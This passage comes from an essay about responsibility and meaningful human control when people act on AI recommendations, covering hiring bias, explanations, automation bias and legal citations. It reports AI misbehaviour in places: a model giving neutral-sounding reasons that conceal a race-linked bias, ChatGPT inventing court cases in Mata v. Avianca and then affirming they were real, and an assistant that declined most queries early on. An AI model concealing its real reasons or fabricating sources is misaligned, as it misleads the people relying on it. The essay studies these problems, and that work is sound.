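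Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested a case similar to that of April's college. They added alumni network membership to anonymous CVs, either at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory, where most students are white. This addition could bias a model's decisions, although a college can signal prestige or region as well as race. In its written reasoning, the model gave neutral-sounding justifications instead. Baum and colleagues expected Herbert to become suspicious when he saw the college in the explanation, but a model's written reasoning may never mention it.

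Looking inside the model is not yet a reliable alternative. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) judges an explanation by whether it helps someone predict how the output would change if the input did. In one example, the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed what a short piece of code does in 26 of 30 responses. When two quantities in the code were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30. A good explanation of the error would mention the misleading names.

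They then tested three tools that make a model's internal activity readable. An AI agent that used these tools predicted the effects of such changes no better than one that only read the conversation. The tools often identified both the relevant feature of the input and the resulting behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. The same kinds of tool had helped find quirks that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, so success at that task may not carry over to finding ordinary mistakes.

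Changing the input and running the system again is a more direct test. Herbert could resubmit April's application with a different college and see whether the recommendation changes. He would need to guess which detail to change, repeat the test several times because a language model's output can vary between runs, and get his employer's permission. Even then, he would learn only that the college made a difference. Baum and colleagues find this type of explanation incomplete, but it may be enough to detect discrimination.

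### Do explanations help people catch errors?

People can miss a system's bias even when they make the final choice themselves. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with the help of simulated language models that preferred applicants of certain races. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time. This suggests that people who make the final decision will not notice a biased recommendation without help, though the experiment did not test whether explanations would have helped.

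A bad explanation of an AI recommendation can be worse than none. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to other models that had to predict the effects of changing the input. The explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The predictors were all models, and people may react differently. But an experienced recruiter has a similar problem if a plausible explanation leads her to abandon a sound judgment.

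Making people think before they accept an answer may help. Karnatak and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos as evidence that this can reduce excessive reliance on AI without stopping people from relying on it when they should. But they warn that slowing people down does little for users who are already paying close attention to the wrong thing, such as a misleading explanation or an unreliable confidence score, because they will only study it more carefully.

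A user needs an explanation that they can check against something outside the system. For example, the user can check "April has less management experience than the other candidates" against the candidates' CVs, but "April is a weaker overall fit" gives them nothing specific to check.

### Lawyers who cite invented cases

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers submitted a filing that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. The cases had plausible names, quotations and summaries. When others questioned whether the cases existed, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT, which wrongly answered that they did. The court sanctioned both lawyers and their firm for submitting the fictitious opinions and continuing to defend them after the other side and the court raised doubts.

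Like Herbert, the lawyers may not have known what they were doing under the relevant description, "citing cases that do not exist". But they could have found out by looking the cases up, without an explanation of why ChatGPT had produced those names. Asking ChatGPT again was not an independent check. Their ignorance was their own fault, so they were at least indirectly responsible for misleading the court.

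Whether a user needs an explanation depends on what might be wrong with the decision. An invented case is wrong whatever caused the program to produce it, so a lawyer can find the error by checking the output alone. But discrimination depends on why an applicant was excluded, so Herbert could verify every sentence in the system's report on April without discovering that her race had affected the result.

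Checking is sometimes harder than it was in *Mata*. Magesh and colleagues (2025), discussed by Karnatak and colleagues, evaluated three legal research tools that link their answers to sources. The tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of the queries. Some of these answers cited a real case that did not support the claim. To discover this, a lawyer has to find the relevant passage, work out whether it is part of the ruling or only a remark with no binding force, and make sure that later decisions haven't overturned it. The difficulty doesn't excuse her for including a citation she hasn't checked, because she can leave it out if she has no time, but the tool saves her less time than it seems to.

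Karnatak and colleagues therefore propose that users of generative AI should have epistemic access in a practical sense, which citations alone do not provide. They ask for three things:

- **Linked evidence.** The user can verify that the source given for a particular claim supports that claim.
- **Inspectable retrieval.** She can see why the system selected those sources, and whether it left out qualifications or conflicting evidence.
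- **Contestability.** She can challenge the answer and get it corrected when she finds a problem.

A lawyer with all three could open the cited passage beside the claim, notice that the search had missed a later ruling, and have the answer revised. The evaluation of legal tools is directly relevant only to linked evidence. Karnatak and colleagues leave the question of how much access is enough in a given setting to further research.

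Their proposal suits the lawyer better than it suits Herbert. Linked evidence shows whether a claim is well supported, but something else may have led the system to make it. A hiring system could link April's rejection to a true statement in her CV even though it excluded her because of her college. Inspectable retrieval comes closer to what Baum and colleagues want because it concerns how the system arrived at its answer, but it shows only which documents the system used, not how it weighed them. A user who has to rule out discrimination also needs evidence of what caused the recommendation, for instance from repeated tests with altered applications.

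### Is it enough to warn users that AI can make mistakes?

The notice in some AI products saying that AI can make mistakes is true, but it only informs the user of a general risk. Herbert already knew of that risk in the version where he disagrees with the system, and he still can't tell whether April's exclusion is due to a bug or a bias. The notice can't help him distinguish a fair recommendation from a discriminatory one, because it would be the same beside both.

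A general warning can still affect what a user is responsible for. A lawyer who has read the notice can't claim she didn't know the program might be wrong. The notice gives her a reason to look up the cases, and she can do so. Herbert has the same reason for caution but can do much less about it. At most, the warning makes him responsible, like Sparrow's artillery officer, for taking a risk with a fallible system. It doesn't enable him to know that he is discriminating against April.

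The more specific a warning is, the more it tells the user about the case at hand. It would help Herbert to know that the system had given lower scores to graduates of historically Black colleges in tests, and it would help him more to know that April's own score rises when someone replaces the name of her college. If he knew that and still excluded her without further consideration, he could hardly claim ignorance.

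Karnatak and colleagues also consider generic disclaimers inadequate. In their view, a useful warning tells the user what to do about a particular weakness in an answer, such as check an authoritative database. The warning should also be maintained when the user asks further questions. ChatGPT met neither standard in *Mata*, because it presented the invented cases without any such warning and then answered that they were real when the lawyer asked.

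People can also stop learning from warnings when there are too many. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA, an AI assistant for policy and development research that declines to answer when its documents don't support a claim. When it had only about 50 reports, it declined 40–70% of the time, and users concluded that it was not very capable. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 reports, the rate fell below 10%, and users could read a refusal as a sign that the evidence was missing. This was not a controlled experiment, and the assistant had also become more useful in the meantime.

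It is hard to produce warnings that appear only when they should. Karnatak and colleagues cite research in which models that scored well on standard tests still could not reliably recognise when none of the available answers to a medical question was correct. Models also tend to state high confidence regardless of their accuracy. Karnatak and colleagues would therefore base warnings on other signs of trouble, such as poor search results or conflicting sources.

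## What control must a user have?

Suppose Herbert's company gives him a truthful explanation of every recommendation, and he learns that the software lowered April's score because of her college. Suppose also that the software sends out rejection letters whatever he clicks. He knows what is happening to April but can't stop it, so it would be odd to hold him responsible for her exclusion.

A user can lack control even when her clicks take effect. She may be too tired or bored to use the power she has, or she may accept recommendations out of habit, regardless of the case in front of her. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for oversight include causal power, which a user lacks if her clicks do nothing, and self-control, which she lacks if she is too tired or bored to act. If she accepts recommendations out of habit, she lacks what philosophers call guidance control.

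### Why a working override is not enough

A user who can reject a system's recommendation may still not be in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give several reasons for this. She may be able to influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter more. A recruiter, for example, might be free to strike any name off a shortlist but never see the hundreds of applicants the software had already removed. The user may also lack the information or the options to do anything useful, as when her whole job is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. Or she may misunderstand what the system can do.

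The reflex example seems to conflict with a case from Sterz and colleagues, who think that a worker makes a real decision when he slams the stop button as a robot is about to injure someone. The two cases probably differ in what caused the movement. The worker pressed the button because he saw that someone was in danger and would otherwise have left it alone, whereas the person watching the light would press the button whether or not there was a good reason to.

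### Guidance control

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a theory of this difference in 1998. They focus more on how a decision came about than on what else the person could have done. On their view, a person has guidance control over an action if the mechanism that led to it was her own and was moderately responsive to reasons. A mechanism is whatever process produced the decision, such as deliberation, a habit or a phobia.

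A mechanism is moderately responsive if, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, it would lead the person to recognise strong reasons to act differently and to act on them. If someone with agoraphobia recognises that a person in the street needs help but can't leave the house, he lacks guidance control over staying inside.

The mechanism is the person's own only if she has taken responsibility for it. She has to see that her decisions affect the world and that other people may praise or blame her for those effects, and she must have appropriate evidence for both beliefs. This rules out decisions that result from brainwashing, subliminal persuasion or strong nudging. Some strange ways of deciding still qualify. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows the method is random and can't blame the coin for the result.

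Suppose two recruiters both accept the recommendation to exclude April. The first reads April's file and would have objected if she had found a strong reason to. She has guidance control even though she did what the software recommended. The second accepts 200 recommendations in a morning without opening a file, so she would have excluded April however good the application was. Her clicking isn't responsive to reasons, but like the person with the coin, she chose to decide this way. If she is to blame for April's exclusion, she is to blame because she earlier decided to stop reading the files.

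The user's employer may share the blame, or deserve most of it. A screen with a large green button for accepting and three long forms for rejecting might count as a strong nudge, but it is hard to say how strong a nudge must be before the decision stops being hers. Whether she is responsible also depends on how one describes the process behind the decision. The same process sounds responsive to reasons when described as "reading the file and then deciding", but might not when described as "reading the 200th file of the day with ten seconds left".

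### Can a user with only one option be responsible?

Guidance control does not require that the person could have done otherwise. The best-known argument for leaving this requirement out is a thought experiment that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and can make him do it, perhaps by manipulating his brain, but will interfere only if Jones is going to decide otherwise. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there.

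A similar thing could happen in a benefits office. An official reads an applicant's file, agrees with the software's recommendation to refuse the claim, and refuses it. She doesn't know that the override is broken and that the claim would have been refused even if she had tried to grant it. If the refusal was unjust, she can hardly excuse herself by pointing to a fault that played no part in her decision.

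Frankfurt concluded that a person is not responsible if she acted *only because* she could not have done otherwise. Suppose a second official thinks the refusal is wrong but clicks "refuse" only because she knows that the override does not work. She has an excuse that the first official lacks, although their screens are identical.

Critics such as David Widerker, Carl Ginet and Robert Kane have raised a dilemma for Frankfurt's argument. Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide. If the sign guarantees the decision, something earlier determined what Jones would do, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility will deny that he is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided differently, so he had an alternative. Philosophers still disagree about this. The benefits office example avoids much of the dispute because the software controls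 only the outcome. The first official could have decided to grant the claim, and she would then have tried to help.

She is therefore responsible for her decision to refuse the claim, but she was useless as a safeguard because nothing she decided could have protected the applicant. An organisation needs an override that works if it wants protection from the software's mistakes. If it only wanted someone to blame, it could manage without one, as long as its staff usually agreed with the software and didn't discover the fault.

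In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants with only one selectable action were in a position similar to the second official's. They could reject every action on the screen, but that would not have saved the drone. In each critical situation, participants heard a sound, watched for ten more seconds, and then had up to seven seconds to choose.

The group with one selectable action was the only one that felt less responsible for the final crash. Over the first nine situations, it also chose successful actions more often and faster than the other groups. This is not very surprising, because the simulated AI never removed the right answer, so the one remaining button was the correct one. It is more surprising that people with two options did no better than people with six. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making overseers feel less responsible,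 provided some meaningful choice remains, but in their experiment removing options improved accuracy only when a single option was left.

The participants with six options felt more responsible than those with one, even though neither group could have prevented the final crash. Perhaps some of the actions looked plausible, and they assumed that another choice would have worked. A company could exploit this by leaving one useless alternative on the screen so that its operators keep feeling responsible for outcomes they can't change. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices.

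### Ability, authority and responsibility

Even a user with real options may lack the attention, skill or time to use them. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driver who has the final say over an automated car. After an hour with nothing to do, she may have lost track of the traffic, and after a year her driving skills may have faded. The car may also alert her to a danger only at the last second. In each case she still has the authority to take the wheel but is less able to do so safely. Something similar can happen to a manager who signs off hiring recommendations without taking part in the assessment.

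To deal with such cases, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues (2012), in *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*. A person's ability to control a system should not be smaller than her authority over it, and her authority should not be smaller than her responsibility:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Ability includes the skill to notice what is happening, decide and act, and the tools and time to do so. Authority is what the person is entitled to control. Neither can be measured on a scale. The rule means roughly that a person should answer only for what she has the authority to decide, and should have authority only over what she can handle.

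The hospital doctor who has ten seconds to check each output of a diagnostic program has authority over every diagnosis, but she may have time to catch only the obvious mistakes. The hospital could give her more time or stop holding her responsible for mistakes that take a minute to find. Giving her the power to overrule a second program would worsen the imbalance between her authority and her ability to find mistakes.

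The rule seems sensible as a guide to assigning duties in advance, but it works less well as a test of blame after something has gone wrong. A driver who gets drunk is less able to control her car, yet she is still fully responsible for the crash. A person's responsibility can also exceed her authority in an emergency. Suppose a factory worker sees a robot about to crush a colleague and can reach a stop button that only supervisors may press. She should press it anyway, and few people would accept her lack of authority as an excuse if she didn't.

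An organisation could also satisfy the rule by giving its users no authority and no responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues partly guard against this. They hold that only humans can be responsible, so the abilities and authority of the whole system, including its software, must match the responsibilities of particular people, such as engineers, managers and users. If the users have no authority, someone else must therefore be responsible for the decisions.

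### Measuring a user's influence

An employer might want to know how much difference its users make in practice. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, use information theory to measure what they call causal responsibility, the share of the outcome that comes from the human alone.

Let X be the user's choice and Y the system's output, each of which is either yes or no. The entropy of X, written H(X), measures in bits how uncertain the choice is. It is 1 if the user says yes half the time and 0 if she always says yes. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has already seen the system's output. The user's responsibility is the ratio of the two:

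Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

(Douer and Meyer also print an expanded version of the numerator, H(X,Y) − H(X). This must be a slip, because the conditional entropy is H(X,Y) − H(Y).)

Suppose the system recommends yes and no equally often, and the user follows 95% of each kind of recommendation. She then says yes half the time, so H(X) is 1. The remaining uncertainty is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, which is about 0.29, and this is also her score. The same calculation for other users gives the following results:

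| Recommendations followed | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

Douer and Meyer tested the measure in two laboratory experiments, in which people sorted items into two categories with the help of systems of varying quality. They compared the score a perfectly rational user would get, the score each participant's actual choices produced, and how much participants thought they had contributed. The theoretical scores correlated strongly with the other two, except among people who were poor at the task but had a much better system. These people relied on the system less than they should have and so took on more responsibility than was optimal. Douer and Meyer conclude that when a system is far more capable than its user, her causal contribution will be small even if her formal role is major.

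Treating these scores as measures of moral responsibility has an obvious problem. A user who ignores both the system and the case and decides by tossing a coin gets a perfect score of 1. A user who always does the opposite of what the system recommends gets 0, because her choice can be predicted from the system's output.

The measure also doesn't distinguish careful users who agree with the program from careless ones. Suppose a radiologist reads every scan before looking at the program's answer, and her conclusion always matches it. She scores 0, just like a colleague who never looks at the scans. Like Jones, she acted for her own reasons, and she is no less responsible for her decision just because it would have been the same without them.

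The measure is more useful as a warning sign. If a company's reviewers score 0.02 over thousands of cases, the company should find out whether they are reading the files. But it shouldn't reward them for raising the score, because the easiest way to raise it is to reject good advice.

### Meaningful human control

The idea of meaningful human control concerns the whole arrangement of people and machines, not just what a single user can do. It comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners argued that humans should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars liked the principle, but nobody had worked out in detail what it required.

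Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven answered by extending guidance control. They treat an AI system, its operators and their equipment as parts of the mechanism through which people act, and ask whether the whole mechanism responds to reasons and whether it belongs to anyone. These questions give them two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you watch Federer win a Wimbledon final on television and turn it off, believing he has won this year's final. In fact, rain had stopped play and the channel was showing last year's final. Play later resumes and Federer wins. Your belief was true and you had good grounds for it, but you would have believed the same thing if he had lost, so your belief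 didn't track the result.

A system can be right by luck in the same way. The program that recognised wolves by the snow behind them gave correct answers until it mistook a husky in the snow for a wolf. To track the relevant reasons, a system must respond to the right factors and ignore the wrong ones. In a hiring system, April's score would have to fall if she were less qualified and stay the same if only her race were different. Herbert's system fails at least the second condition.

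In Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' formulation, the tracing condition requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to at least one person who designs or interacts with it and who properly understands, technically and morally, what it does, what it can do and what effects it might have. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from drunk driving, a standard example of indirect responsibility, and then consider cases involving more people and more machinery.

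A pilot whose aircraft has a collision avoidance system should normally defer to it in a split-second emergency, though she can override it, for example when the other pilot has plainly overridden his. If the system prevents her from doing the right thing, she may be responsible for the collision because she failed to check beforehand what it would let her do. But she can't check everything herself, so she relies on engineers, mechanics and inspectors, and if one of them was careless, that person may be responsible. Designers must not make it impossible for users to check what a system will let them do.

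A company can't meet the tracing condition just by naming someone as responsible. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that in the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, arbitrarily designating the safety driver as responsible would not have been enough. The responsible person needs suitable training and a technically feasible way to act. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask for more than the original account did. They want people to know they are responsible when they make a morally significant decision about a system, and organisations to record such decisions so that anyone investigating a harm can find the ones that led to it.

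Both conditions can hold when a particular user has almost no control. The system doesn't always have to respond to the user's reasons, since responding to those of its designers or of legislators may be enough. The person who understands the system may also be a designer. If Herbert's company had an excellent system that its engineers understood perfectly, and Herbert merely forwarded the letters, the system might well be under meaningful human control, but Herbert would not be the person in control. An employer who cites the account to hold a user responsible therefore has to show that the user is the person who meets the tracing condition.

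### What if the reasons don't settle the matter?

The tracking condition seems to assume that there is a right response for the system to give. Kozlovski objects that the reasons often don't determine one. He borrows Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, but they aren't equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, and usually it doesn't. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination and thinks it is very common.

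He examines three proposals for deciding which reasons a system should track:

- Herman Veluwenkamp proposes that it track only normative reasons, not motivating ones. Kozlovski doubts that this is always appropriate. A gambling addict may have no good reason to go to a casino, but it is far from clear that his self-driving car should refuse to take him.
- Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose a "moral operational design domain", an explicit boundary around the situations and moral considerations that the system has to handle. A car's domain might exclude any judgment about where its passengers want to go, which would take care of the gambler.
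- Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose ranking reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. When Lucy takes the wheel of her automated car, it gives way to her immediate wish to drive. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, it takes back control, because her wish now conflicts with the more general aim of safety.

According to Kozlovski, none of these solves the problem. Good reasons within a well-drawn boundary can still leave a choice open, as they do in the choice between law and the clarinet. A ranking would settle more cases, but only by measuring the reasons on a common scale that may not exist. He imagines an officer whose soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages. He thinks it would be absurd to calculate the ideal punishment with software that gives numerical weights to justice, deterrence and reconciliation, though someone could write such software.

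One reply is that if the reasons allow either of two responses, a system that chooses one of them has not ignored any reason. Perhaps tracking should require only that the system avoid options that the reasons rule out. Kozlovski similarly concedes that, for blame, it may be enough to know that a decision did not rest on clearly bad reasons. Herbert could use an explanation showing this to rule out discrimination.

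The objection is stronger when a user has to justify the choice. Suppose a system recommends giving an organ to patient A based on A's age. Patient B has other factors in her favour, so the doctor still can't say why A should have it *rather than* B. And if the software resolved every such case the same way, for example by favouring the younger patient, the hospital would in effect have a policy that nobody had chosen.

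One option is for the system to make no recommendation when there isn't enough reason to prefer either choice, though Kozlovski points out that it might be of little use if such cases are common. Another is to tell the doctor which trade-offs the designers built in. Ruth Chang, whose work he discusses, argues that when two options are "on a par", a person can commit herself to one of them and thereby give herself a new reason to choose it. If Chang is right, a user's control matters most in these cases, and a system that marked both patients as acceptable choices would let the doctor decide between them. Kozlovski leaves the solution to future research.

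### Whose reasons reach the system?

A system can't respond to reasons it never receives. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) argues that reasons often fail to reach a system because people in authority do not treat others as credible sources of knowledge. Miranda Fricker calls this testimonial injustice when it results from prejudice, as when a doctor discounts a woman's report of pain because he thinks women exaggerate.

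Pozzi and Santoni de Sio's example is NarxCare, a system that scores patients in the United States on their risk of opioid addiction or drug abuse. Its makers have not fully disclosed how it works, but the factors reportedly include a criminal record and the distance a patient travels to a doctor or pharmacy. A patient may travel far because she is visiting many doctors to collect prescriptions, or because she lives in the countryside or has a complicated illness. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio report that 20% of the patients the system flagged for this kind of "shopping" had been diagnosed with cancer. They also describe a woman with endometriosis whom a hospital discharged because of her high score, without letting her explain. Her record turned out to include her pet's medication.

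They identify three ways in which a patient's reasons can get lost. Doctors may treat her as a source of data rather than as someone who can tell them things. If this happens repeatedly, she may lose confidence in her ability to contribute. Or she may be able to explain her situation but keep quiet because she expects nobody to listen. The evidence for the first is better than for the others. Studies have found that clinicians often cut conversations short after seeing a worrying score, but the claim that NarxCare leads patients to silence themselves is largely conjecture, though plausible.

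Pozzi and Santoni de Sio say that epistemic justice enables tracking. It is a further condition in the sense that tracking depends on it. Better data alone would not satisfy this condition, because a doctor needs to know some things that only the patient can tell them, such as how she lives with her pain.

A defender of NarxCare might answer that the system tracks the reasons of the authorities who want fewer opioid prescriptions. The original account allows this, since it doesn't specify whose reasons count. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio reply that control by lawmakers is not enough here. Lawmakers can't answer for the particular responsibilities that arise between a doctor and her patient, so the doctor herself must have meaningful control.

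On paper the doctor has control, because she is free to prescribe opioids to a patient with a high score. But if she does, she may be legally liable and could lose her licence. If she refuses for this reason, Aristotle would probably compare her to the sailor who throws his cargo overboard, who has a good reason but whose act is still his own. Fischer and Ravizza, however, think coercive threats can deprive a person of guidance control. Whether she is to blame for refusing may depend on how likely the penalty is and how much her patient is suffering. Either way, her employer and the regulator can't use her freedom to prescribe as proof that she was in control.

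## Do people still judge for themselves once an AI has answered?

A doctor who refuses her patient opioids because of a NarxCare score may be afraid of losing her licence. But users also let a system decide for them when nobody is threatening them, even though they have time to think and could decide otherwise.

Such users may lack independent judgment. A person exercises independent judgment when they form a view of the case on grounds other than the system's answer and that view can change the decision. The recruiter who accepted 200 recommendations unread had no view of her own. A colleague who reads every file forms a view, but if he drops it whenever it differs from the software's recommendation, it doesn't affect who gets an interview.

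### Two kinds of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue despite available evidence against it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early example from aviation. In 1992, Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Although other cockpit indicators contradicted the checklist, 75% of the pilots followed it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

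A pilot who relies on the autopilot may also miss a problem when it gives no alert, such as an altimeter reading that no longer matches the flight plan. Mosier and colleagues later called this an error of omission, and following a false cue an error of commission.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In weak automation bias, the user doesn't look at evidence that contradicts the system, though she easily could. In strong automation bias, she looks at it and follows the system anyway.

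A study by Lyell and colleagues illustrates weak bias. In it, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs using simulated software. In simple cases, wrong advice increased errors of commission by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake.

One cited example of strong bias is a study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without an AI system. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the experts gave up their own assessment for the system's. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse.

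Jovchevski and colleagues argue that bias depends on whether an expert trusts a system more than its performance warrants, however confident she feels. They are responding to the doubt that strong bias exists. An expert who isn't sure of her own estimate may be reasonable to follow a system that has done well before, and it is hard to imagine her following it if she were certain it was wrong. In their example, a loan officer hesitantly judges that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy, but the software labels the applicant high-risk. The officer follows the software because it has usually been right, even though he knows that its data contain too few people with such incomes.

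Jovchevski and colleagues consider his decision biased if it turns out to be wrong. But his grounds for it were just as poor if the loan turns out well, so he seems equally biased in that case. Similarly, the 38 worsened estimates don't prove that the pathologists were biased each time, since anyone who sensibly follows good advice will sometimes be misled.

Klingbeil and colleagues found clearer evidence in a trust game. Participants saw another player's record and judged whether that player would cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% of the control group still cooperated, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

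### When following a wrong answer is not bias

In the first version of his story, Herbert excludes April because an accredited system recommends it, and he has no evidence that anything is wrong. His decision isn't automation bias, because that requires evidence against the system's recommendation.

The evidence must also be accessible in practice. Jovchevski and colleagues count it as accessible if someone with the expertise for the role could recognise the conflict by making the best use of her abilities. Information in a database isn't accessible if finding it would take unreasonable effort.

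Suppose a benefits office gives an official 500 recommendations to approve in an eight-hour day. Even without a break, she has under 58 seconds for each. If it takes five minutes to read a file properly, she can read 96 and has to approve the other 404 almost unread. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, there are 25 errors, and about five of them will be in the 96 files she reads, assuming she picks those at random. Even if she catches all five, about 20 people will receive the wrong decision.

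Jovchevski and colleagues do not count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias. They apply this to reports that Israeli analysts spent only a few seconds on some of the targets generated by a system called Lavender. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had no time to verify a target, the resulting killings were wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system. The official in the benefits office might still be at fault if she could safely have told her manager that her workload was impossible and didn't. But even if she were trained to be more vigilant, she would still have only 58 seconds.

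Someone who follows a system to protect herself isn't showing automation bias either, because she isn't acting out of excessive trust in it. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools were particularly reliable, but preferred to use them because they reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions.

Such pressures can nevertheless turn into bias over time. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) argues that tight deadlines and productivity targets, combined with repeated experience of helpful outputs, lead officials to accept recommendations routinely. An official who first approved files unread because she was busy may keep doing so even when she has time to read them.

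### Negligence, autonomy and the duty to judge

Jovchevski and colleagues regard weak bias as a form of negligence. The user meant no harm, but she had the information and her role required her to consult it, so she ought to have known better. Of the philosophers in the earlier debate about culpable ignorance, FitzPatrick would probably agree, while Zimmerman and Rosen would ask whether she had ever realised she was being careless.

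A user with strong bias has consulted the evidence, so she is not negligent about checking it. But Jovchevski and colleagues think she still falls short, because her action is not fully autonomous and she neglects a duty to exercise judgment.

Their argument about autonomy uses the example of a radiologist whose program classifies a nodule in a patient's lung as benign. He notices the nodule's irregular, spiky edges and the patient's years of smoking, which he knows are warning signs, and judges that the nodule is probably not benign. Yet he discharges the patient without follow-up because he regards the program as the greater authority. On one common view, people act autonomously only if they don't act on beliefs they could easily recognise as inconsistent, and the radiologist seems to fail this test.

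But he may not be inconsistent. If he thinks the program is the better judge, he may have concluded, all things considered, that the nodule is benign. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that their argument covers only users who are confident in their own assessment. For other users, they offer a weaker one. Someone can reasonably keep trusting a system after one mistake, but if she repeatedly gives up correct judgments for wrong outputs and never trusts the system any less, she may have lost some of her ability to revise her beliefs.

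They also argue that an organisation can make its staff stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide. If a caseworker has to justify every disagreement with the software but never has to justify agreeing, disagreeing takes more work and becomes unusual. She also gets less practice at assessing cases, so she has less reason to trust her own judgment. This seems the most convincing of the three arguments, though it also makes her seem less to blame for deferring.

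The argument about duty comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Some critics of these weapons hold that a machine can't appreciate the value of a human life, so letting it decide whom to kill disrespects human dignity. Jovchevski and colleagues infer that a person in the loop must exercise her own moral judgment, and they extend this to other decisions with grave consequences. In their view, she owes the people affected a justification based on the details of their case, such as the edges of a patient's nodule. If she defers to the system, she can cite only its general reliability, which Jovchevski and colleagues consider insufficient on its own when the stakes are high.

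They add that a harmful error seems morally more troubling when it results from such deference than when a fully autonomous system makes it. This is debatable, since the patient is equally ill in both cases, and a person in the loop might at least have intervened. But deference is worse in that the radiologist's signature leads the patient to believe a doctor's judgment decided her treatment, when his judgment had no effect on it.

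The charges of lost autonomy and neglected duty are in tension, because someone who isn't acting autonomously usually has at least a partial excuse. Both could still be true of a user who knew she was becoming dependent on the system and did nothing about it. She would be indirectly responsible for her later mistakes, as a drunk driver is for a crash.

Jovchevski and colleagues don't claim that deferring to an AI is always wrong. It may be rational when the system is much better than people at a task they can't check.

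### How often do people follow wrong answers?

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in contrast to strategically delegating a particular task, as when someone uses a calculator. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered questions designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

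In the first experiment, some participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Participants consulted it about half the time. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many participants would have given the tempting answer anyway. People without the chatbot answered only 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with access to it answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Access to a faulty chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and the drop was probably larger among people who actually consulted it. Access also made people more confident, even though about half of the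 chatbot's answers were wrong.

The experiments don't show how much thought people gave to the answers they accepted. Shaw and Nave counted it as surrender when a participant followed a wrong answer, but the participant might have checked the explanation and found it convincing. Still, each question contained everything needed to solve it, so people who accepted a wrong answer without trying to solve the question themselves showed something close to weak automation bias.

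AI advice may also make people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong, and even when people had an incentive to be accurate. However, the AI in the study was designed to be wrong almost every time, and people might react differently to one that was usually right.

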